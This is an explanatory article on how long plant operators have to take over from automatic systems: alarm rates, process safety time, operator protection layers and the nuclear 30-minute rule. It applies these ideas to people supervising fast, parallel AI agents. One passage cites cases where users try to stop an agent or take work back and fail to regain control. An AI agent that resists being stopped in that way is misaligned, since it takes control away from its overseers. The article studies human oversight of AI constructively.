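# Human takeover time in process plants and with fast, parallel AI agents

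## What does it mean for a person to take over from an automatic system?

Human takeover is the transfer of control from an automatic system to a person, usually because something has gone wrong that the system cannot handle. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have depended on it for decades. Their engineers have methods for working out how long an operator has to act and deciding when a machine must act instead. The same problem now arises with AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by operating software tools), where harm can develop in seconds and one person may be responsible for many agents at once.

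### A plant control room

A modern process plant mostly runs itself. Its basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the loop into three parts. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the reading with a target value (the set point) and computes a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or motor makes the correction. If the liquid in a vessel rises above its set point, the controller opens the outlet valve further until the level comes back down. Many such loops hold the plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and levels steady, each repeating its cycle at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

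The operator watches all this on screens and adjusts set points when conditions change. For long stretches there may be little to do. When something needs attention, an alarm should alert the operator. The industry standards explained in exida's *Alarm Management* define an alarm as a sound or visible sign to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Messages for the maintenance team and notices that need no prompt action are therefore not alarms. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE (Health and Safety Executive), adds that every alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

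A separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, backs up the operator. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, this system closes a valve or shuts down a unit without operator action, which engineers call an automatic trip. The trip is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which people can leave it without further harm developing. NIST notes that designers often keep the safety system independent so that a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it too.

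The operator is one of several layers of protection. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) places the alarms and the operator's response between the ordinary controls and the automatic trip. If the operator is too slow, a later layer should still catch the fault.

### An AI agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent is usually built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model its task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model responds with a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to delete. The software executes the call, adds the result to the record, and returns the record to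 the model for the next call. Each tool call is one action. An agent fixing a bug might read a file, edit it, run the tests, read the error messages and edit the file again. It continues until it finishes or asks a question, or until someone interrupts it.

This is a little like a control loop, which also measures, computes and acts. But a level controller does one task by following a rule that an engineer wrote, while an agent can do anything that its tools and permissions allow. Agents are also easier to copy than plant equipment, because a company that has to build a second distillation column can add a second instance of an agent (another running copy) just by starting it and paying for the computing. Some systems already divide a job among several agents, and in February 2026 Anthropic described such systems as working autonomously for hours.

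A person can supervise an agent by approving each action before it runs. The agent waits for approval, so a slow reviewer delays the work but causes no harm. A person can also let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong, and then it matters how quickly they step in. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, tend to move from approving actions to interrupting them as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) to around 9%. Anthropic takes this rise as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That seems plausible, although the figures don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent a problem.

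### The four steps of a response

Plant engineers divide an operator's response into four steps, which Akintoye and Harrow call "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". If the pressure in a distillation column is rising, the operator has to notice the alarm, work out whether the cooling has failed or the gauge is wrong, decide whether to restore the cooling or cut the heat, and carry out that decision. Someone supervising an AI agent goes through the same steps. They see an alert, read the agent's log to see what it has been doing, decide whether to stop it, correct it or leave it alone, and issue the command.

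The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses almost the same division. Its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method for estimating how likely an operating crew is to fail, covers detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution. Understanding here means fitting information into one's mental model until the situation makes sense. The method also includes a fifth function, coordination between teams, which matters whenever the person who spots the problem lacks the authority or access to fix it.

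All of these steps take time, and a takeover can only work if

time required < time available.

The time required is the operator's response time, from the first step to the last. The time available runs from the alarm to the last moment when a human action can still prevent the harm. Akintoye and Harrow compare the response time with the process safety time, which is the interval between a failure in the plant and the hazardous event if no protection acts. Engineers estimate this interval from the plant's physics. The time available to the operator is normally shorter, because the alarm comes after the failure. In the NRC method, analysts take the time until a key measurement would cross its safety limit and subtract the delay before the operators receive and acknowledge their cue.

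Neither side of the inequality is a single number. Crews differ, and so do plant conditions on the day. The NRC method therefore treats both times as probability distributions and calculates

P_t = P(time required > time available),

the chance that the crew runs out of time. It then combines this with P_c, the chance that the crew makes a mistake even though it has time enough, to get the overall probability of failure:

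P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

An average response time is a poor basis for deciding that people can be relied on, because most crews' times cluster around the median but a few crews take far longer. For that reason, the NRC's staff recommend a skewed curve, the lognormal, for the time required. In an invented example, the window is exactly 20 minutes, the median crew needs 10, and a crew one standard deviation slower than the median takes about 1.65 times as long. About 8% of crews would then miss the window, even though the typical crew has twice the time it needs.

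If the comparison comes out badly, the job should go to a machine or the design should change. One nuclear standard, summarised by GlobalSpec, sets criteria for deciding whether a safety action may rest with the operator or whether the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

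Bainbridge's paper is better known for a related observation, that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which tends to be the rare and difficult interventions. Automation also takes away the daily practice that would have prepared people for those interventions, so their manual skills fade. An operator who has only been monitoring also lacks a detailed picture of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this and must act on very little information.

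### Stopping and taking over

A person needs to understand more about an automatic system to take over from it than to stop it. To take over, they must understand what state the system is in and be able to carry on its work or repair it.

Akintoye and Harrow's simulated distillation column shows the difference. It normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure and has a design limit of 5.3 bar. When they closed the valve at the top, the vapour could not escape and the pressure rose. The trip point in their design was 0.9 bar. A trip in such a case typically cuts off the heat, and this doesn't depend on a diagnosis of why the valve closed. The column is then safe but produces nothing.

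Bringing the column back under manual control takes much longer. The University of Waterloo's instructions for a teaching column begin with the cooling water. The operator then gently heats the liquid at the bottom until it boils, returns all the condensed vapour to the column until it is running stably, raises the heat step by step, and only then opens the feed and product flows. At each stage someone has to judge whether the column is ready for the next. A Digital Refining article on automating these start-ups describes an early phase in which the trays still leak liquid, and vapour can bypass them, so the column does not yet behave as it will in normal running.

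This is also a dangerous period. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) told plants restarting after Hurricane Harvey in 2017 that start-up needs more care than normal running, because many activities happen at once and people run many of the automatic systems by hand. When the CSB investigated an accident at a unit making methomyl, a pesticide, it found that the causes included operators having too little training on the control system they were restarting with, and nobody having tested and calibrated the equipment beforehand.

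AI agents are even easier to stop, but taking over from them can be just as hard. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and made the same distinction between interruption, where the user pauses or halts the agent, and takeover, where the user assumes control of the task. Most interruptions do not seem to lead to a takeover. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In the largest group (32%), users were supplying missing information or corrections. In only 7% of cases did users want to do the next step themselves, and in another 7% they had received enough help to go on alone.

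Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database table to a new one in batches, deleting each batch from the old table after copying it. Someone notices a mistake and kills the process when 40% of the records have moved. The agent can do no more damage, but the records are now split between two tables, one batch may be in both, and the company's website still looks up every record in the old table. To take over, a person has to find out which batches moved, check whether the agent copied them correctly, and then either finish the job or reverse it. Unlike the column's trip, which engineers designed to end in a safe state, killing a process leaves the work in whatever state it had reached, and customers may keep running into errors until someone fixes it.

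For this reason, Feng and colleagues argue that an interruption can work only as well as the system handles actions that are in progress or just completed. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agents, describes a clean stop as one where the agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels pending actions, saves a checkpoint, reports its status and waits for explicit permission to resume. Even a working stop button may not be enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes cases where users cannot easily pause or redirect an agent from cases where they try to stop it or take the work back but do not regain control.

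In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much effort it takes to pick up an agent's unfinished work. They interrupted a coding agent at fixed points in 75 programming tasks, froze the files, and had a second agent continue. Some second agents received only the files and the original task, while others also got the first agent's full record or a set of notes. When both agents were the same model, the second needed a median of 99 steps with the files alone, 41 with the full record and 53 to 55 with notes. The extra information improved the results less than it reduced the effort. On work still incomplete at the handoff, second agents with only the files finished 14% to 24% of tasks, depending on the model, and the best form of handoff raised this to between 24% and 28%.

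The successors in this experiment were AI agents, so the numbers cannot be converted into minutes of a person's time. But a person would have to do the same reconstruction, and would probably read the record much more slowly. A full record that helps a second agent could be too long for a person to read during an emergency.

### Latency and throughput

An overseer can run out of time because latency is too high or throughput is too low. Latency is the delay between an action and the moment a response to it takes effect. Throughput is the number of actions or alerts that someone can examine in a given period. NIST draws a similar distinction between industrial control and office computing. Industrial systems need a prompt response but only modest throughput, whereas office systems must handle a high volume and can often tolerate delay. Plant operators sometimes have to respond promptly and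 handle a high volume at the same time. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, according to the HSE, staff faced a flood of alarms for five hours before the explosion.

Suppose a person needs two minutes to deal with each alert about an AI agent. If an alert arrives every ten minutes and the harm follows 30 seconds later, the person is always too late, despite being idle most of the day. Now suppose the harm takes an hour to develop but an alert arrives every minute. The person handles the first alerts in time, but 60 arrive each hour and the person clears only 30. After an hour, 30 are waiting, so a new alert will wait another hour, which is too late to prevent the harm. Two more people would solve this second problem but not the first, because extra staff do not shorten the two minutes each alert takes.

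## How does a plant's physics set the time an operator gets?

A refinery or chemical plant holds large amounts of liquid and heat. When a valve sticks or a pump stops, the flow through it changes almost at once, but the levels and temperatures that can cause harm change gradually, as liquid or heat builds up. That delay gives the operator time to act.

In an upright tank, the level rises at a rate of

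(flow in − flow out) / cross-sectional area.

A petrol tank 25 metres across has a cross-section of about 490 square metres. If 100 cubic metres flow in every hour and nothing flows out, the level rises by about 20 centimetres an hour. Heat behaves in much the same way. The temperature of a well-mixed liquid rises at a rate of

(heat in − heat out) / (mass × specific heat),

where the specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree. Fifty tonnes of oil with a specific heat of 2 kilojoules per kilogram, receiving 1 megawatt more heat than it loses, warms by 0.6°C a minute. If the danger lies 30°C away, it arrives in 50 minutes.

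Conditions in some parts of a plant change much faster. A vessel full of gas holds far less mass than the same vessel full of liquid, so a small amount of extra material or heat can change the gas's pressure or temperature a lot. A small vessel with a large flow through it can fill or empty in minutes. A reaction that gives off heat can speed itself up, because most reactions run faster as they get hotter. Engineers therefore have to work out the time available for each hazard separately.

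### From the alarm to the last useful action

Akintoye and Harrow begin with a simple estimate:

time to hazard = (hazard value − alarm setting) / rate of change.

The hazard value is the level, temperature or pressure at which the harm happens. Engineers rarely know it exactly, so Akintoye and Harrow use the equipment's design limit instead. They work out the rate of change from the flows of material or energy through the system.

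The operator can't use all of this time. A valve needs time to close, liquid already in the pipe keeps arriving, and a hot vessel goes on heating its contents after someone cuts the fuel, so the time available (the window) is shorter:

window = time to hazard − time the plant takes to respond.

In an invented example, a tank has an alarm at 80% full and overflows at 100%. Its outlet has jammed shut and the level is rising by 0.5% a minute. The tank will overflow 20 / 0.5 = 40 minutes after the alarm. The feed valve takes two minutes to close, so the operator has a window of 38 minutes. A faster fill or a later alarm shortens it sharply:

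| Case | Rise per minute | Alarm at | Time to overflow | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tank | 0.5% | 80% | 40 min | 38 min |
| Faster fill | 2% | 80% | 10 min | 8 min |
| Later alarm | 0.5% | 95% | 10 min | 8 min |
| Both | 2% | 95% | 2.5 min | 30 s |

The two minutes for the valve hardly matter in the original tank, but in the last case they take up 80% of the time.

The estimate also assumes that the rate stays constant, which can be badly wrong for a reaction that speeds itself up. Suppose a reactor's alarm sounds at 100°C, the danger point is 140°C, and the temperature is rising by 1°C a minute when the alarm sounds. The formula gives 40 minutes, but if the rate doubles with every 10°C, the reactor reaches 140°C in about 13 and a half minutes. Akintoye and Harrow therefore check each estimate against a dynamic simulation, a computer model that follows the plant's behaviour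 over time.

Sources also differ on when process safety time starts. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, defines it as starting at the failure, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017). Akintoye and Harrow cite the same standard but count from the alarm setting in their own formula.

If the outlet of the invented tank jams when the tank is 60% full, the level takes 40 minutes to reach the alarm and another 40 to reach the top. The process safety time is 80 minutes, but the operator's window is still 38, so treating the first figure as the operator's time would more than double it.

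Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that maintains the standard, gives a similar example on the Kenexis *Functional Safety Podcast*. When a reactor's cooling pump fails, the coolant keeps moving for a while. Heat then builds up, and the temperature climbs through its normal range before it reaches the trip point, where the safety system acts. The sensor sits inside a metal pocket that has to warm up too. All this may take minutes, none of which the safety system can use. In January 2025 Marszal expected the next edition to base its requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which counts from the moment the measurement reaches the trip point. The set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 still contained the 2016 edition, so the older definition remains in force.

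The term "operator response time" causes similar trouble. EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use engineering equipment, publishes a widely used guide to alarm systems. Its glossary entry *Operator Response Time* defines the term as the time from the alarm until action is required, which is the window the plant allows rather than the time a person needs. A figure of "20 minutes" in a design document could mean either, so it is worth checking which.

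### Alarm rationalisation

Computer control made it very easy to add alarms. In Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, two veteran control engineers recall that the old alarm panels had room for only a few alarms, and each had to be justified. After computers replaced the panels, control rooms went from 60 alarms to 6,000. Many of the new alarms had default settings that nobody had thought about.

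exida's *Rationalize Your Alarm Management Problems Away* describes alarm rationalisation as choosing the alarms a plant needs, determining their settings, and recording the basis for each one in a master database. The record covers each alarm's cause, consequence, corrective action and time to respond. For the invented tank, it might list a jammed outlet as the cause, an overflow as the consequence, closing the feed valve as the corrective action, and 38 minutes as the time available. If the team reviewing the alarms cannot name a corrective action, the signal should not be an alarm.

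This takes a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends a facilitator, experts from several disciplines and feedback from operators. It allows an existing plant to start with the alarms that repeat most often and needlessly, and to review the full list only if that isn't enough.

Nick Sands, co-chair of the American alarm standard ISA-18.2, told Control Global that the review team compares the time available with the longest time an operator would take to complete every action. If the time is too short, the plant may need faster instruments, or the team can move the alarm closer to the normal operating value so that it sounds earlier. But an alarm too close to normal operation will go off for trivial reasons. Moving the invented tank's alarm from 80% to 60% would lengthen the window to 78 minutes, but if the level normally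 varies between 50% and 65%, the alarm would keep sounding when nothing was wrong, and operators would learn to ignore it.

Sands also points out that the consequence that matters for an alarm is the one an operator can still prevent, which may be much milder than the worst that could happen. If an automatic trip will prevent an explosion, the operator may only be able to save some production. Once the trip has acted, the operator may have nothing left to prevent, and the control system should then show a message rather than sound an alarm.

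### When an operator counts as a protection layer

Some alarms protect only the product or the equipment, but others form part of the case that a plant is safe. For those, engineers have to quantify how often the operator will fail, often using a layer of protection analysis. This multiplies the frequency of a dangerous failure by the probability that each independent safeguard doesn't work. Engineers usually assume a 0.1 probability that an operator's response to an alarm will fail, so including the operator makes the calculated accident frequency ten times lower.

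A failure probability of 0.1 is harder to achieve than it may sound, because it has to cover both slowness and mistakes. In the earlier example of a 20-minute window, about 8% of crews ran out of time. To keep the total at 0.1, the crews that had enough time could get the response wrong in only about 2% of cases.

According to a Kenexis training course, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, an operator counts as a protection layer only if there is an actual alarm rather than just a reading on a screen, someone is always present to notice it, the procedures and training are suitable, and there are about 20 minutes before the hazardous condition. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains that the operator must also be independent of the original failure. A person who opened the wrong valve doesn't count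 as the safeguard against that error, because the fatigue or poor instructions that caused it may still be there when the alarm sounds.

Bridges and colleagues check the timing by adding up the parts of the response:

detection time + decision time + time to carry out the action ≤ window.

The method allows five minutes for the decision in a simple unit where the operator needs little or no diagnosis, and ten where the operator has to work out the cause. Both figures assume a clear signal and a troubleshooting guide. If the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault, the method gives no credit for the operator's response. It usually requires a window of more than five minutes for a response from the control room and more than ten for one out in the plant, and the window should be at most half the process safety time. If the operator has less than 15 minutes, the analysts must justify a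 probability of 0.1 with a calculation or data from drills.

The hypothetical tank passes easily with its 38-minute window, just under half of the 80-minute process safety time. If the window were eight minutes, taking five to decide would leave only three to notice the alarm and close the valve.

These sources give minimum times from 5 to 20 minutes, and the EEMUA guide recommends 20 to 30. The figures differ partly because the lowest is a minimum for simple, tested responses, while the higher ones are rules of thumb for design. None of them means that an operator becomes reliable at a particular minute.

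In some analyses, an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which a joint task group of regulators and industry wrote after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, contains a worked example. An independent alarm sounds 40 minutes before a petrol tank would overflow. The response needs no diagnosis and takes 30 minutes in the worst case, and more than one competent operator is always in the control room. The example therefore uses a failure probability of 0.01 for the operators and adds 0.007 for the alarm equipment, for a total of about 0.017.

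The final result is one accident with several deaths in about 2 million years, against a target of one in a million years. This result depends heavily on using 0.01 for the operators' response to that alarm. With the more usual 0.1, the same calculation gives about one accident in 310,000 years, which misses the target. The example also counts operators a second time, for responding to the ordinary level gauge. HSE itself warns that one major distraction on the site could prevent both responses, and the Kenexis course teaches analysts not to count the operator more than once.

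Regulators and standards call for more evidence when a plant claims that an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts such an alarm in the same category as automatic safety systems, even though a person takes the final step. According to Primatech, the second edition of IEC 61511 calls for a formal human reliability analysis. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, in *Getting the most from your safety alarms*, think a well-designed safety alarm could reach a factor of 100 but say this is difficult in practice. Where operators are overloaded or false alarms are common, they suggest giving the alarm no credit.

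### Fast hazards and automatic trips

Sometimes the calculation shows that an alarm would come too late to be a safety measure. Akintoye and Harrow found this when they applied their method to the distillation column described earlier, which recovers xylene, a raw material for plastics. Besides the rise in pressure, they simulated two other hazards:

| Hazard | What they simulated | Normal value | Alarm setting | Limit |
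|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot gas leaving a compressor | Refrigerant valve to a condenser upstream closes | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C |
| High pressure in the column | Valve at the top closes | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar |
| Low liquid level at the bottom of the column | Feed stops, level gauge fails and outlet valve opens fully | 33% | 20% | 5% |

The pressures are above atmospheric. In the third case, Akintoye and Harrow assumed that vapour would break through the liquid outlet once the level fell below 5%.

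In all three cases, the time from alarm to limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that the 2007 edition of the EEMUA guide recommended for a safety alarm. (PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that EEMUA issued a fourth edition that year.) Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of these alarms could count as an effective protection layer. Operators would have even less time than these figures suggest, because the two counted up to the limit without subtracting the time the plant takes to respond.

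Earlier alarms would not have helped much with the pressure. The limit is 4.7 bar above normal pressure, and the alarm already sounds 4.4 bar below the limit. Even an alarm set at normal pressure, which would sound constantly, would add only about 7% to the time if the pressure rises steadily. The same change would add about 45% for the compressor and 87% for the liquid level, but an earlier alarm on either would still sound during normal running.

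Plants use an automatic trip for hazards like these. Marszal says on the Kenexis podcast that the whole trip must typically finish within ten seconds: one for the sensor, one for the computer that makes the decision, and eight for the valve. Bridges and colleagues allow an operator ten minutes, 60 times as long, just to decide what to do in a complex unit.

PTQ (2025) describes a refinery project in Britain where a water spray cools high-pressure steam before it enters older pipes. The new pipes can take 480°C, but the older ones are designed for only 280°C. If the spray fails, a high-temperature trip protects the older pipes by closing a valve to cut off the steam.

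Trips have their own delays. The metal pocket around a temperature sensor can take 5 to 40 seconds to respond, according to PTQ. Marszal's rule of thumb is that a valve takes about one second to close per inch of diameter, so a 30-inch valve needs about 30 seconds. Engineers also have to compare these delays with the time the hazard takes to develop. If the trip is too slow, they need a faster one or a different design.

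A trip can also fail. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at Buncefield, a faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding. The separate switch that should have shut off the incoming fuel also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

Plants also have reasons to avoid unnecessary trips. Each one stops production, strains the equipment and leads to a hazardous restart. One large chemical plant in the Control Global discussion went from two shutdowns a year to fewer than one in five years. Among other improvements, it installed three sensors and used the middle reading, so a single faulty sensor could no longer shut the plant down.

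Many plants therefore set an alarm just before the trip point. If there is time, the operator can correct the problem or recognise a false reading, and the plant keeps running. If the operator is too slow, the trip acts, and the plant loses production but keeps its material contained. Occasionally the operator has to back up the automatic system. Sands recalls an incident in which the automatic safety system failed, and luckily there was still time to shut another valve by hand.

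### The nuclear 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators in several countries go further and set a general minimum time before a plant may depend on its operators. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. The systems must also be large enough to keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human help. An emergency cooling tank, for example, should hold enough water that nobody has to refill it or switch to another supply early on.

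Regulators start the 30 minutes at different points. The Western European regulators' association, WENRA, counts from the initiating event, such as a pipe break. ONR counts from the moment the operators receive an indication that a safety system needs to act. These two moments are often nearly the same, but when they differ, ONR's rule is stricter because the time the instruments take to detect the fault doesn't count toward the 30 minutes.

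ONR combines this rule with a calculation for each fault. Suppose the operators get their first indication at minute 0, and analysis shows that they will have understood the fault and planned a response by minute 12. The safety case still may not assume that they start acting before minute 30. If the action takes five minutes, they finish at minute 35, so the plant must be able to stay safe without the safety system until after then, with some margin. If the plant needed the safety system by minute 25, the operators could probably start it in time, but ONR would still expect the plant to have an automatic system. If the operators needed 40 minutes to understand the fault, the safety case would have to use 40 minutes instead of 30.

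ONR's 30-minute rule rests on the idea that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet know what is happening. The rule gives them time to get over the initial stress and think, and it makes designers provide enough automatic protection early in the design. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. Any such study would give a different answer for each fault and each plant. The period does not restart each time new information arrives.

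Actions out in the plant take longer because someone has to get there. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests allowing at least 60 minutes for them, compared with 30 for actions in the control room. For a plant action directed from the control room, ONR instead expects at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus the time staff need to pass on the instruction, reach the equipment and operate it, which may bring the total to more than 60 minutes for a distant valve.

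ONR may accept less than 30 minutes when the signal is unambiguous, the action is simple, nothing else competes for the person's attention, and the person can see straight away whether it worked. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm can count as a safeguard much sooner than that, because the driver is already controlling the load, only a few easily recognised faults are possible, and the right response is always to stop the crane. ONR may also accept a shorter time for leaving a building during a chemical leak. Companies running older plants that cannot meet the 30-minute rule need to show why automation isn't reasonably practicable, and that the operators have enough time with a margin for uncertainty.

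The rule also applies only to the faults that a plant's design must withstand. Estimates of a plant's overall risk and planning for severe accidents use the most realistic times available, although ONR tells inspectors to treat claims about early operator action in severe accidents with considerable caution.

The United States considered a time criterion too. NRC's *Item B-17* describes a question opened in 1978 about whether plants should automate some of the operators' safety actions. In a 1982 assessment, the staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. These assumed rates are consistent with ONR's view that the early period is the most error-prone. The staff estimated that new criteria would cost $72 million. In 2000 they closed the question without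 new requirements because they judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. American practice relies more on working out the time for each action, and the American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) gives methods for calculating and checking those times.

ONR's rule still lets operators act during the first half hour. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically, as long as this doesn't interfere with its proper working. If a system fails to start or doesn't work properly, they may step in to restore it. They may also act early for commercial reasons if the action can't undo what the safety system is doing. But the controls should not let anyone switch off or turn down a working safety system while plant signals still show that it is needed. An operator who misreads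 the situation might then shut down a healthy reactor and lose its electricity output, but could not turn off emergency cooling that the reactor still needs.

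## How quickly and reliably do plant operators respond?

An operator's speed depends on how many alarms need attention at once and how hard the cause is to find. In one set of simulator tests, trained operators dealt with simple alarms in under half a minute each. In another, every crew failed a task they had 100 minutes to complete, because their procedures and instruments did not cover it.

### How many alarms operators receive

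The EEMUA guide recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 uses much the same values, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article by two people involved in testing those values. Engineers usually call more than ten alarms in ten minutes an alarm flood.

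Reising and Montgomery (2005) set out EEMUA's whole scale in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* and added two bands where the guide left gaps (2 to 5 alarms in normal running and 10 to 20 after an upset).

| Alarms in ten minutes | Average in normal running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
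| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive; operators very likely to abandon the system |

EEMUA warns that even fewer than ten alarms may be difficult after an upset if several of them need a complex response.

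Measurements give some support to the limit of ten. Reising and two other colleagues had earlier studied video recordings of operators handling upsets in a training simulator, and estimated that each alarm took an average of about 49 seconds. Other research suggests that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time. Allowing for this gives 49 / 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

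Control rooms often exceed these limits. Reising and Montgomery collected alarm records from 37 consoles, covering one to three months for most of them. Each console was normally run by one operator, and most were in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the target for normal running, and about a quarter fell in the manageable band. The records included upsets and shutdowns, which raised the averages. But the companies had better data for their better consoles, so the sample probably understates alarm rates across the industry. An earlier HSE survey in Britain found about five alarms per ten minutes.

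All 37 consoles had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms. Two never went above 20, though perhaps only because nothing serious went wrong during data collection. The other 35 all had periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 of them had at least one period with more than 100.

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives higher figures, from the vendor Matrikon. Average rates ranged from 5 to 9 alarms per ten minutes, depending on the industry, and peaks from 180 to 350. In Matrikon's figures, 35% of alarms were high priority and only 25% low, whereas EEMUA recommends 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low.

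A few alarms can produce most of a plant's alarm activity. At one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85% of it, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The average rate fell by 26%, from about ten alarms every ten minutes to about seven, which is still far above the guideline.

### The Louisiana State University experiments

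Plants had generally accepted these limits. To find out whether they were correct, the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to test people on a pipeline simulator.

*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) describes the first experiment, which had 39 volunteers, engineering and construction management students according to Chemical Processing. They handled alarms at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in ten minutes, once with a display that listed alarms by time and once with a display that grouped them by priority. Their response times were about the same at every rate up to ten. At 20 they responded significantly more slowly, and Uhack calls the drop in performance severe. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the slowdown. The volunteers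 also let low-priority alarms wait so that they could respond faster to high-priority ones.

The test was unrealistic because the students had no experience, each run lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than the guidance recommends.

In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), Buddaraju then tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs, at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. This time the mix of priorities followed the guidance. The operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, and response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms. At 30, a queue began to form. The operators kept up their speed on high- and medium-priority alarms by giving less time to the rest.

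The seven-second difference between 19 and 26 seconds may not be due to the alarm rate alone, because the operators used only the chronological display at 15 alarms and only the one grouped by priority at 30. Average response times were slightly shorter on the grouped display, although this improvement wasn't statistically significant. If it was real, the higher alarm rate slowed the operators by more than seven seconds.

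The professionals also repeated the students' runs at 10 and 20 alarms. At 10 alarms, the two groups did about equally well, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. Operators' performance on quiet shifts may therefore not predict which of them will cope with an upset.

### How busy alarms keep an operator

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time that the alarms take up:

utilisation = alarms in ten minutes × seconds per alarm / 600.

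Above 1, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them, and a backlog grows.

| Case | Alarms in ten minutes | Seconds per alarm | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals at the lowest rate | 15 | 19 | 0.475 |
| Professionals at the highest rate | 30 | 26 | 1.30 |
| Highest rate, if they had not slowed down | 30 | 19 | 0.95 |
| EEMUA's upset limit, with the estimate from training videos | 10 | 49 | 0.82 |
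| A flood of 100 alarms | 100 | 26 | 4.33 |

At the lowest rate, the professionals were busy a little under half the time. At the highest, 30 alarms arrived every ten minutes and required 13 minutes of work, so the professionals could deal with only about 23 of them. After an hour at that rate, roughly 42 alarms would be waiting, and an operator who took them in order would reach a new one after 18 minutes.

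Operators avoid this delay for important alarms by leaving the low-priority ones, which works only if the priorities are sensible. With EEMUA's recommended mix, 24 of the 30 alarms are low priority, so leaving seven does little harm. With the mix in Matrikon's figures, only seven or eight are low priority. The operator would have to ignore nearly all of them to keep up, and if any more alarms came in, would have to leave more urgent ones too.

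The professionals couldn't keep up because they slowed down. At 19 seconds each, 30 alarms would have filled 95% of their time, and they might just have managed, at least if the alarms had come at even intervals. But each alarm took longer because they had to spend more time assessing the new ones. An operator's capacity therefore can't be treated as fixed, since it may shrink when it is most needed.

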